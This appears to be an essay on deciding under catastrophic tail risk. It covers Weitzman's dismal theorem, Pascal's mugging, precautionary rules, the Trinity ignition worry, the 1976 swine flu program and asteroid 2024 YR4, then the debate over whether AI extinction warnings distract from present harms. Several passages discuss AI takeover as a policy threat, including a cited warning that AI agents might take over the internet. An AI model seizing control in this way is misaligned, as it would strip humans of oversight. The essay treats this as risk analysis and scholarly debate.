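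Nordhaus's strongest objection is that Weitzman's formula, without the floor, treats near-zero consumption as infinitely bad rather than extremely bad. Suppose a killer asteroid might hit the Earth and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. The formula implies that the world should pay even if the probability of impact is 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus also argued that ice-core records show that climate sensitivity is at most about 12°C, and that the theorem doesn't include any policies. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, for example, even an infinite expected loss would be no reason to spend money trying to stop them.

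Weitzman had already accepted in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) that economists can remove the infinity, but the large number that remains depends on how they remove it. A cap on temperature doesn't cap the damage. One common formula puts the damage from 10°C of warming at 19% of output. After two centuries of 2% growth, people would then be 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times, which is hard to believe if the heat could kill people in much of the world.

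Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from the chosen formula, and Weitzman is right that ordinary-looking choices about the tail can determine the answer. Dietz (2011), in *High Impact, Low Probability*, put fat-tailed distributions into a climate model and found some support for both views. The results depended strongly on the tail, but under some plausible assumptions, how the future was discounted still mattered.

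### Weitzman's remedy

Weitzman wanted researchers to put less effort into refining the most likely outcomes and more into learning how fat the tail is. He also wanted governments to find out in advance how they could thin it quickly. His example was research into geoengineering, such as cooling the Earth with particles in the upper atmosphere, as an emergency measure with possibly nasty side effects. He did not conclude that the world should spend everything on climate change. The useful economic question is then how much of the tail each measure removes and at what cost.

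This kind of preparation matters more when people can't undo a mistake. If emissions stopped, about 70% of the extra carbon dioxide would still be in the air after a century and 40% after a thousand years, so waiting to see how bad the warming gets is a poor plan. Weitzman also argued that a policymaker who gives equal credence to a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed model should lean towards the fat-tailed one, because preparing too late can be worse than preparing too early.

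Advanced AI resembles Weitzman's problem, because there are no past AI takeovers to study and the possible loss has no obvious limit. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among the half-dozen or so other dangers to which his theorem might apply. He judged climate change more worrying, but admitted that this might be "little more than raw intuition". The theorem can't rank dangers that each have an unlimited expected loss, so it doesn't help a government divide a budget among them.

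Proposed solutions can have fat tails too. Weitzman gave the example of buried carbon dioxide that might escape. Similarly, a government that took control of all advanced computing to prevent an AI takeover could make a permanent dictatorship easier.

### Pascal's mugging and the devil's tickets

Nordhaus's asteroid resembles Pascal's mugging, a puzzle that Yudkowsky described in 2007 and Bostrom retold in 2009. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance that he will keep his word at one in a quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. The expected gain is 1,000 days, so Pascal should apparently hand over the wallet. One answer is that bigger promises deserve less belief, since the mugger can make them just as easily. But this helps only if the probability falls at least as fast as the reward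 grows. The dismal theorem depends on the same comparison, with losses in place of rewards.

Published estimates of the risk from AI, mostly between 0.4% and 10%, are far too high to count as a Pascal's mugging. The puzzle is more relevant to a single grant or career, whose chance of preventing a catastrophe can be tiny. In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) argued that it is hard to dismiss such efforts without also dismissing seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. He added that it would be naive to put extinction risk ahead of everything else if the chance of preventing extinction were only one in a quadrillion.

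In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that people should accept such bargains. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) defines it as the view that any bad outcome is less bad than some tiny chance of an extreme disaster, and any good outcome is less good than some tiny chance of an enormous good. Most people find this absurd, but *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that the alternatives also have serious problems.

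In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that has a 99.9% chance of giving ten years. This seems a good trade, and so does the next, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 happy years, but its chance of working is below one in 10^21, and the person dies that night.

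Anyone who ranks these tickets has three choices:

- **Reckless:** accept every trade, and so give up a certain good for an almost nonexistent chance of a larger one.
- **Timid:** refuse some trade, even though the reward could grow without limit and the probability would hardly fall.
- **Inconsistent:** prefer each ticket to the one before it, but not the last ticket to the first. Philosophers call such preferences non-transitive.

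Recklessness also has less obvious drawbacks. A reckless person would prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any certain finite reward. Beckstead and Thomas also construct a gamble that a reckless person would value more than any prize it could yield. Whatever they won, they would want to trade it for another turn.

### What it costs to ignore tiny probabilities

A leader could try to avoid recklessness by ignoring every outcome whose probability is below some threshold. Which outcomes are ignored then depends on how finely the leader divides them. A 50% chance of ten happy years is far above any sensible threshold, but a leader who separately listed the countless slightly different ways those years could go would ignore them all, because each has a tiny probability.

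Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the most extreme part of the whole distribution, such as the best and worst 0.001%. This solves the problem of description, but it makes the value of a chance change abruptly at the threshold. A chance of creating 10^80 good lives that is just below the threshold counts as no better than a chance of creating one good life that is just above it.

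Another way to be timid is to put an upper limit on how good things can get. Events that nobody can influence may then change what people should do. If distant galaxies already contained enough happy lives to bring the universe close to the limit, ending poverty on Earth would have almost no value. Beckstead and Thomas also imagine a utopia where a few conspiracy theorists claim that the past was secretly terrible. If the theorists are wrong, the world is already near the limit and further improvements hardly count. The citizens might therefore do better to help a few people in a way that works only if the theorists are right, even though the limit was adopted to avoid such long shots.

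A probability threshold is most dangerous when governments apply it to one risk at a time. A thousand independent dangers, each with a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000, add up to about a 1% chance of disaster every year. A minister who ignored everything below 1 in 10,000 would prepare for none of them. Similarly, a seat belt has well under a one-in-a-million chance of saving its wearer's life on an ordinary trip, but that chance adds up over thousands of trips.

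This paradox doesn't show that leaders should pay the mugger, because in real life a claim about one chance in 10^20 is far more likely to be wrong than right. But a leader can distrust such a claim without treating every small risk as zero.

### Four rules for precaution

Several writers have proposed rules that rely less on exact probabilities. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, and the former options trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb, with his colleagues, proposed versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it. Maximin is an older rule from decision theory.

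| Rule | What a leader should do |
|---|---|
| Maximin | Choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. |
| Sunstein's precaution against catastrophe (2007) | Pay more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe, as people do for insurance, but also count the costs and dangers of the precaution. |
| Gardiner's conditions (2006) | Use maximin only if there are no reliable probabilities, people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, the other options could end unacceptably, and the threats are realistic. |
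| Taleb and colleagues on ruin (2014) | Forbid an activity that could cause global and irreversible harm until its supporters show that it is safe, whatever its benefits. |

The economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known example against maximin in 1975. Someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or a much better one in Chicago, which requires a flight. Maximin favors the New York job because the plane might crash. Under maximin, making a disaster less likely also has no value. If safety research would cut the risk of extinction from AI from 10% to 1%, extinction would still be the worst possible outcome, so a leader who followed maximin would not fund the research.

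The flight to Chicago doesn't meet Gardiner's conditions, because airlines know how often planes crash and the traveler cares about the better job. For AI, the condition that people care little about further gains is hard to meet if superintelligence could add centuries to their lives, as Bostrom assumed. A leader also needs at least a rough idea of the probabilities to judge which threats are realistic.

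Taleb and colleagues start from the fact that ruin is irreversible. A gambler who loses $100 can win it back, but humanity can't recover from extinction. If an activity carries a probability *p* of ruin every year, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 0.1% a year, that chance falls to 37% after a thousand years and approaches zero if the activity never stops. This is a good argument against accepting a small risk that repeats forever. It is weaker if the risk later falls, as in a time of perils. If the danger were 20% in the first century and halved in every century after that, humanity would have about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely.

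The ruin rule also leaves open which activities could cause ruin. Taleb and colleagues applied it to genetically modified crops and called for severe limits. Weitzman, who took tail risk just as seriously, thought these crops were much less dangerous than climate change because natural selection has already tested countless genetic combinations. If leaders had to forbid anything that might conceivably cause ruin, they would have to block a new vaccine because of even an absurd story about how it could do so.

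These rules work least well when both action and inaction risk catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that building superintelligence now carries a 10% risk of extinction but would end other dangers that carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year. Maximin can't rank building it against not building it, because extinction is the worst outcome of both. Gardiner's conditions don't hold, because neither option guarantees an acceptable minimum. The ruin rule forbids building superintelligence, but the same reasoning counts against living with the other dangers indefinitely.

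Comparing the probabilities, as McAleese did, shows that a thirty-year delay would be worthwhile if safety research removed more than the three percentage points of risk that the other dangers would add. Sunstein's approach allows this comparison, and it would also reject the $10 trillion asteroid defense, because no reasonable premium would justify spending that much on a one-in-10^1,000,000 danger. I think this makes it the most useful of the four for a government. But it doesn't specify how large the premium should be, and a leader who paid a generous one against every imaginable catastrophe would soon run out of money.

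### Why AI takeover is a poor example of a black swan

In *The Black Swan* (2007), Taleb defines a black swan as an event that lies outside normal expectations because nothing in the past convincingly pointed to it, has an extreme impact, and is explained afterwards as if it had been predictable. People often use the term more loosely, for any rare disaster. The name comes from Europeans' belief that all swans were white, which lasted until they saw black ones in Australia.

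An AI takeover would have an extreme impact, but researchers have discussed the possibility for decades. In 1965, Good wrote about keeping an ultraintelligent machine under control, and in 2010 even Nordhaus mentioned "robotic enslavement" as a possible tail event. Taleb objected on similar grounds when people called Covid-19 a black swan in 2020, since he and others had warned about pandemics.

Surprise depends on the observer. In Taleb's example, a farmer feeds a turkey every day, and the turkey grows more confident that it is safe until the day the butcher kills it. The slaughter is a black swan for the turkey but not for the butcher. An AI takeover could likewise surprise a government that had ignored the warnings, but calling it a black swan would give ministers an undeserved excuse.

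A real black swan in AI would be a kind of failure nobody has described yet. Governments can't design a specific safeguard against it, but they can prepare ways to detect unexpected behavior, report it quickly and shut systems down.

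## Three past decisions: the first atomic test, swine flu and an asteroid

People have often had to make decisions about possible catastrophes without an agreed rule. American physicists tested the first atomic bomb in 1945, although some of them had worried that it might set the air on fire. In 1976 President Gerald Ford tried to vaccinate the whole country against a swine flu that might have become a pandemic. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid a 3.1% chance of hitting the Earth. None of these disasters happened, but a good outcome is weak evidence of a good decision, since most people who play Russian roulette once survive.

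### Could a bomb set the air on fire?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked colleagues in Berkeley, California, what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. Air is mostly nitrogen. If the explosion made it hot enough, pairs of nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release energy, which would heat more nitrogen until the reaction spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be head of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, traveled to discuss this with his superior, Arthur Compton. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) write in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that the two men thought they needed more experiments to be sure the reaction wouldn't spread this way.

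Meanwhile, Hans Bethe, later head of theory at Los Alamos, calculated how likely the reaction was. In a 1991 interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled finding it "just incredibly unlikely". Teller then asked the physicist Emil Konopinski to study the problem in more detail. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the results in 1946, a year after the test, in a report that stayed secret until 1979.

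They compared the energy that fusion would add to the hot air with the energy the air would lose. The fragments from each fusion pass some of their energy to electrons, which then give off X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they escape instead of heating more nitrogen. The fire can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than the X-rays carry it away. Nobody had measured how easily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. Even then, the losses were always larger than the gains. The margin shrank at very high temperatures, but only bombs far bigger than any then planned could have produced those. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and lacked experimental support.

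Bethe (1946) added a check from astronomy in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. A bomb heats the surrounding air to about a million degrees, while the center of an ordinary star is at about 20 million. Stars contain plenty of the elements found in air and water, which would have been used up if they reacted easily at such temperatures. Bethe treated this only as supporting evidence, since estimates of the temperatures inside stars also depend on theory. He wanted physicists to repeat the analysis before anyone tested an improved bomb.

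Later evidence supported them. In the early 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee measured the reaction and found it even less likely than Teller had assumed. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb 2,500 times as powerful as the one tested in 1945 without setting the air on fire.

### Compton's disputed limit

The physicists' rule for going ahead is less clear. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton for a magazine in 1959. According to Nautilus, a science magazine, Buck reported that Compton would proceed only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million, and that the scientists' estimate met this limit. In Horgan's version, Compton approved the test after calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million. Buck's figure is a limit, and it is about nine times higher than Horgan's, which is an estimate.

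Bethe rejected the whole story. He wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere, and he told Horgan that Compton had never seen his calculations. The physics also gives some reason to doubt Buck's account. Comparing energy gains with losses shows whether a fire would spread but doesn't produce a probability, so a figure such as three in a million could only reflect someone's doubt about whether the comparison was right.

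If used as a rule, the three-in-a-million limit would have been less cautious than it sounds. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to an expected loss of about 7,000 lives. Buck also quoted Compton as saying that slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking the end of mankind, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Germany surrendered before the test took place.

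### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to include doubt about a calculation in an estimate of risk. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

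*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

The first half covers the case the report describes, and the second covers the case in which the report is wrong. The table shows how much the second half can matter.

| Report's estimate | Chance that its argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is flawed | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
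| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | About 1 in 900 million |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9.99% |

A small doubt makes the risk in the top row a thousand times larger than the report's estimate, but barely changes the risk in the bottom row. A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the estimate, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion.

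A one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis which suggests that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also give examples of different kinds of error. Lord Kelvin relied on an inadequate theory when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because physicists didn't yet know that radioactivity heats rock. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units.

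The third example, a faulty model, comes from Los Alamos. In 1954 its designers expected a hydrogen bomb to yield four to eight megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had left out the contribution of one kind of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. An error of that size wouldn't have mattered in 1945 if Bethe was right that the air was many powers of ten away from a chain reaction. Still, the miscalculation shows that experts can be wrong in a field they know well, even when the stakes are high.

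The formula can also be applied to the limit of three in a million attributed to Compton. Suppose the physicists' argument ruled out a fire completely if it was sound, and had a one-in-1,000 chance of being unsound. To stay below the limit, the chance of a fire given an unsound argument had to be below 0.3%. If there had been a second, independent argument that was equally reliable, the chance of both being unsound would have been one in a million, so the risk would have been below the limit even if a fire was certain in that case. Bethe's comparison with the stars was only partly independent, because it relied on some of the same nuclear theory as the first argument.

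Ord and colleagues were mainly concerned with particle colliders, machines that smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Before a collider opened at Brookhaven in New York State, physicists considered whether it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter too. They put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of containing an error, which is more than a million times the two-in-a-billion figure.

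The argument did turn out to have a flaw. It relied on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth or the stars we can see, but people can only live on a planet that has survived, however many others have not. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was lower than the original, at less than one in a trillion a year. The conclusion that the collider was safe still held, though nobody could have known that it would while the flaw was undiscovered.

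The question about the larger collider near Geneva was whether it might create a black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist, in a talk, put the chance of disaster below 10^(−40). Nobody can be that sure of a human argument. A better defense was the physicists' series of arguments, each of which would still work if the previous one failed. They expected any black hole to evaporate. If it didn't, it should carry an electric charge, and the Earth would already have trapped similar black holes made by natural collisions. If that was wrong too, black holes should have swallowed old dense stars long ago, but astronomers can still see those stars.

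Ord and colleagues still thought more analysis was needed. If people would accept 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good argument for a figure that low. A physicist could answer that 0.15% is a generous limit, since a mistake in a safety report doesn't make a black hole that destroys the Earth likely. The method's weakness is that it depends most on this probability, which is also the one people know least about.

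Another objection is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that when there is no plausible mechanism, holding the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world as dropping it, so the two risks cancel out. The method is useful only where somebody has described how the action could cause the disaster, as Teller had.

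### Swine flu and the decision to vaccinate everyone

In February 1976 the US Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified an unusual flu virus in samples from recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. The virus normally infected pigs and resembled the one thought to have caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study written for the US health secretary, reports that thirteen recruits fell ill, one of whom died, and that up to 500 caught the virus. Nobody could find another outbreak among people anywhere in the world.

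On 10 March a committee of experts met to advise the government. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but none of them gave a number at the meeting. One leading flu researcher, Edwin Kilbourne, thought a pandemic very likely and had written that they came every eleven years. (Thirty years later, in Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, two leaders of the program quoted a newspaper's warning that the next one might be due after a gap of 37 years.)

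Drug companies grew the flu vaccine in eggs, which they had to order within about two weeks. Russell Alexander, a member of the committee, asked at what point the government would store the vaccine instead of injecting everyone, but he got no answer. David Sencer, the director of the CDC, had already discussed a stockpile with his staff, who thought it would be useless. The vaccine takes two weeks to work, while the flu makes people ill within days, and air travelers could spread it across the country before doctors could respond. Sencer therefore combined manufacture and mass vaccination in a single proposal, which he described as "go or no go".

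The danger sounded more certain as officials described it to one another. Sencer wrote in a memo that a pandemic was a "strong possibility". After meeting him, the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year. Mathews had asked how likely this was, and an official had answered "unknown". He reasoned that the probability was therefore above zero, and that no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that the odds had seemed too low to act on.

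Ford later described his rule as "gamble on the side of caution". On 24 March he asked a room full of scientists whether anyone objected, and nobody did, though one later regretted keeping quiet. Ford announced the program the same day and asked Congress for $135 million.

In 1976, distrust of probability estimates made the government less restrained, the opposite of the effect Narayanan and Kapoor hope it will have. Sencer and his superior were proud of refusing to give Ford a number, and an unknown chance of a pandemic like 1918's was harder to dismiss than a 2% chance would have been.

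### What the program did

Vaccination began on 1 October. Insurers had long delayed it by refusing to cover the manufacturers until Congress made the government responsible for claims. By mid-December more than 40 million people had received the vaccine through the program, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. Doctors had found only one new case of swine flu that they couldn't trace directly to pigs.

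They had also found cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare illness that causes paralysis and is sometimes fatal. On 16 December the government suspended the program. Officials estimated that vaccination made the syndrome eleven times as likely, with a risk of about one in 105,000 of developing it and one in 2 million of dying from it. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* cites a later estimate of 7.6 times as likely, or about ten extra cases per million people. *Vaccine Hesitancy* reports that over 45 million people were vaccinated, which would mean roughly 450 extra cases at the later rate and about 20 deaths at the officials' rate. *Interpretation of vaccine associated neurological adverse events* reports that studies of more recent flu vaccines have found little or no increase in risk.

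Mass vaccination might have been better than doing nothing if the vaccine worked well, even though many people remember the program as a fiasco. As a rough calculation, suppose there was a 2% chance of a pandemic, and a 2% chance that it would be as deadly as Mathews feared. One chance in 2,500 of a million deaths is an expected loss of 400 lives. Vaccinating all 213 million Americans would have caused about 2,000 cases of the syndrome and about 100 deaths. This comparison doesn't count the milder pandemics that vaccination could have prevented.

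The swine flu decision is much harder to defend when compared with the alternative that Alexander had asked about. In *Reflections*, the last main chapter of their study, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that the government should have separated the decision to make the vaccine from the decision to inject it. Only the order for eggs had a two-week deadline. Officials could have made and stored the vaccine without the risk of paralyzing anyone, planned its distribution, and started vaccinating when a second outbreak reached an agreed size.

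Sencer's staff had a serious objection, because flu can spread quickly. Sceptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that if the virus had reappeared, they could have planned and finished vaccinating within two months. In a fast pandemic, many people would have died in that time. But by October the world had gone more than six months without an outbreak, which made a pandemic less likely than it had seemed in March. Officials did not change course, because nobody had agreed in advance how to respond to such evidence. Neustadt and Fineberg recommend asking at the start what evidence would make officials change course, and what they would do instead.

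### The asteroid that missed

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024. It is about 60 meters wide, large enough to devastate a city. As they gathered more observations, the estimated chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 rose to 3.1%, according to Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all*.

Unlike the officials of 1976, astronomers and space agencies had already agreed on what to do at different levels of risk. An international network of observatories issues a warning when an object more than 10 meters wide has over a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. Space agencies start planning how to deflect the object if it is also more than 50 meters wide and could hit within 50 years. Preparations on the ground, such as evacuation plans, start at a 10% chance of impact within 20 years. 2024 YR4 met the thresholds for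 a warning and for mission planning, but not for preparations on the ground. The European Space Agency's notice *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* says this was the network's first such warning.

The odds rose alarmingly because astronomers had better observations, not because the asteroid had changed course. As a simplified example, suppose they know only that it will cross somewhere along a line 400,000 kilometers long. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometers wide and covers 3.2% of that line. If better observations rule out half the line, the chance of impact doubles to 6.4% if the Earth is on the remaining half and falls to zero if it isn't. An estimate can therefore rise several times before falling to zero, and a rise is no reason to distrust the astronomers.

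In February 2025 new observations ruled out an impact with the Earth, though a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon remained. Most people expected no further information until 2028, because the asteroid was moving away and had become too faint to see. But ESA explains that an international team found two short periods in February 2026 when the James Webb Space Telescope might still detect it. The telescope did detect it, and in March NASA (2026) announced that the asteroid would miss the Moon by 21,200 kilometers. Here, too, the odds changed because astronomers knew the asteroid's path more precisely, not because the path had changed.

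The warning caused little disruption and waiting was safe because the possible impact was nearly eight years away. If astronomers had found the same asteroid eight weeks before a possible impact, a city might have had to evacuate because of a 3.1% risk, even though the asteroid would probably have missed.

### Comparing the three decisions

| | Atomic test, 1945 | Swine flu, 1976 | Asteroid, 2025 |
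|---|---|---|---|
| **Could anyone calculate the risk?** | Partly. The theory was good, but nobody had measured the key reaction. | No. Experts had records of only a few pandemics and relied on judgment. | Yes, from observations and well-tested laws of motion. |
| **Could waiting bring information?** | Yes, but measuring the reaction might have taken years. | Yes. Each month without an outbreak made a pandemic less likely. | Yes, within weeks. |
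| **Was the step reversible?** | No. | Making the vaccine was, apart from the money. Injecting it was not. | Yes. Astronomers could withdraw a warning at any time. |
| **Who bore the cost of a false alarm, or would have?** | The bomb project, and perhaps people who would have died in a longer war. | People who became ill from the vaccine, taxpayers and the CDC. | Mainly astronomers, who gave up telescope time. |

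The decision-makers also had different reasons to lean one way or the other. In 1945 a false alarm would have delayed a project the physicists had spent years on, so they had a reason to accept reassuring calculations. In 1976 voters would have blamed politicians far more for leaving the country unprepared than for unnecessary injections, so Ford and Mathews had a reason to act on weak evidence. The false alarm did contribute to Sencer losing his job, because the next administration thought the episode had made him less effective.

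On these four points, the danger of an AI takeover resembles swine flu more than the asteroid. Nobody can calculate the risk, so experts have to rely on judgment. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that their estimates are often far from tiny. The possibility of a flawed argument therefore changes little for someone who already puts the risk at 10%, but it should worry someone who is almost certain there is none. Waiting shows what AI systems can do, but it may not show what goals a more capable one would have. A company can stop training a model or withdraw it from customers, but it can't recall a model that others have downloaded, and nobody could reverse a takeover. A false alarm would cost AI companies money and could delay useful products such as medicines, while a missed danger could harm everyone. Because the companies make many of the decisions and would pay for a false alarm,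 they have the same reason as the physicists of 1945 to accept reassurance. Governments can still separate preparing from acting. They can now build the ability to test and stop dangerous systems, and agree on what would trigger its use. But the objection of Sencer's staff applies here too, since a stockpiled safeguard is useful only if people can deploy it faster than the danger spreads.

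## Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Preparing for an AI takeover requires money, experts and political attention that governments could instead use against harms AI already causes. Since 2023, some researchers have argued that warnings about extinction draw attention away from the people AI is hurting now. Others answer that both dangers have the same causes, so work on one helps with the other.

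### How the dispute began

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who had warned about large language models in a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", were among the first critics. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they objected that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing, which they listed as worker exploitation, data theft, a flood of synthetic media and the growing power of a few people. They also thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifted blame from the builders to the software. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to answer for their products' outputs.

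Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* said that preventing extinction by AI should be a global priority alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The journal Nature responded in June with an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) identifies two main reasons the editorial gave. It said that doomsday talk encourages countries to race for a supposedly all-powerful technology, which brings AI companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also said that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

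### The case that warnings distract

Extinction warnings could distract from present harms even if the risk of extinction is real. Lawmakers have limited time, and AI companies have a reason to prefer that they spend it on machines that don't exist yet. A promise to control a future superintelligence costs a company little today, while a rule about training data or medical advice costs it money immediately. People harmed by present systems often have little influence. For example, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud based on AI risk profiles, and pushed them into poverty by demanding large repayments.

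Swoboda and colleagues broke the distraction argument into separate claims and found little evidence for most of them. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that growth better than fear of extinction does. Technology executives are influential because they are rich and powerful, as oil and tobacco executives were before them. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Suspicion about motives applies to both sides, since Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, was among those who said attention should go to current problems.

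These examples show that politicians can still act on present harms, but they don't show how many more laws would have passed if nobody had warned about extinction. The warnings do seem to have changed some agendas. Three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 dealt with catastrophic dangers. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords later called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. Critics still objected in May 2026, when Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* quoted Emily Bender, who had signed the 2023 reply, making the same charge to the BBC.

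A deeper weakness of the distraction argument is that a warning can distract people and still be true. A 10% chance of losing control of AI would probably justify taking some attention away from other problems, while a one-in-a-billion chance would justify almost none. Judging whether the warnings get too much attention therefore requires at least a rough estimate of the risk.

### The case for warning about both

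Brauner and Chan (2023), two academics who helped draft the extinction statement and collect signatures, argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that present and future harms have common causes. One is that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably do what their designers intend. They gave the example of an American health program that was supposed to direct care to the patients who most needed it. The program used past spending as a measure of need, and because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, it underestimated how ill they were. The complaints agent in the first section fails in the same way. A second cause is competition, which tempts companies to release products before checking them.

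Present harms can also contribute to future ones. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing AI could worsen other existential risks, even if nobody ever builds a misaligned superintelligence.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price calls *Nature*'s dismissal "little short of reckless". His principle is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it, and *Nature* had no body of expertise that could justify the certainty this required. The principle is a good reason to keep studying the risk, but it is much less useful for deciding how to divide a budget, because a danger can be far too likely to ignore and still deserve less money than another.

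A more precise objection concerns urgency. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after the extinction statement, argued that a global priority must be urgent as well as important, and that a pandemic and a war in Ukraine were already under way. But urgency also depends on how long preparation takes, and Brauner and Chan wrote that even twenty years was little time to create the international institutions AI would need.

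The same reply included a challenge to the company heads who had signed: if they believed that their current or next systems might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centers. This challenge is harder to answer. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and one of the signatories, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, reports that Amodei wanted the industry to slow down, which is far short of shutting down.

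### The Brookings argument

The Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, published a moderate version of the case for present harms in July 2025. *Are AI existential risks real* accepts that alignment is unsolved and that building a superintelligence before solving it would be extremely risky. But it advises policymakers and researchers to give "the bulk of their time and energy" to more urgent problems, because resources are limited and the danger is remote.

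The claim that the danger was remote was based on evidence from early 2025. Recent models had improved only modestly, and 76% of 475 AI researchers in one survey doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce general intelligence. Brookings saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician, and concluded that there was plenty of time to work on alignment.

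That evidence is out of date because METR has found that AI already speeds up research at Anthropic. Even in 2025, the conclusion also depended on how long alignment would take.

The point about limited resources is still sound, and so is Brookings's recommendation to continue research on the misalignment of today's systems. Critics of Brookings could easily accept this recommendation, since the research might provide clues to the larger problem.

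### What 10,800 people thought after reading the headlines

One part of the distraction argument, that people who read about extinction stop worrying about discrimination or job losses, is easy to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024, each with different participants. The first, in February, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

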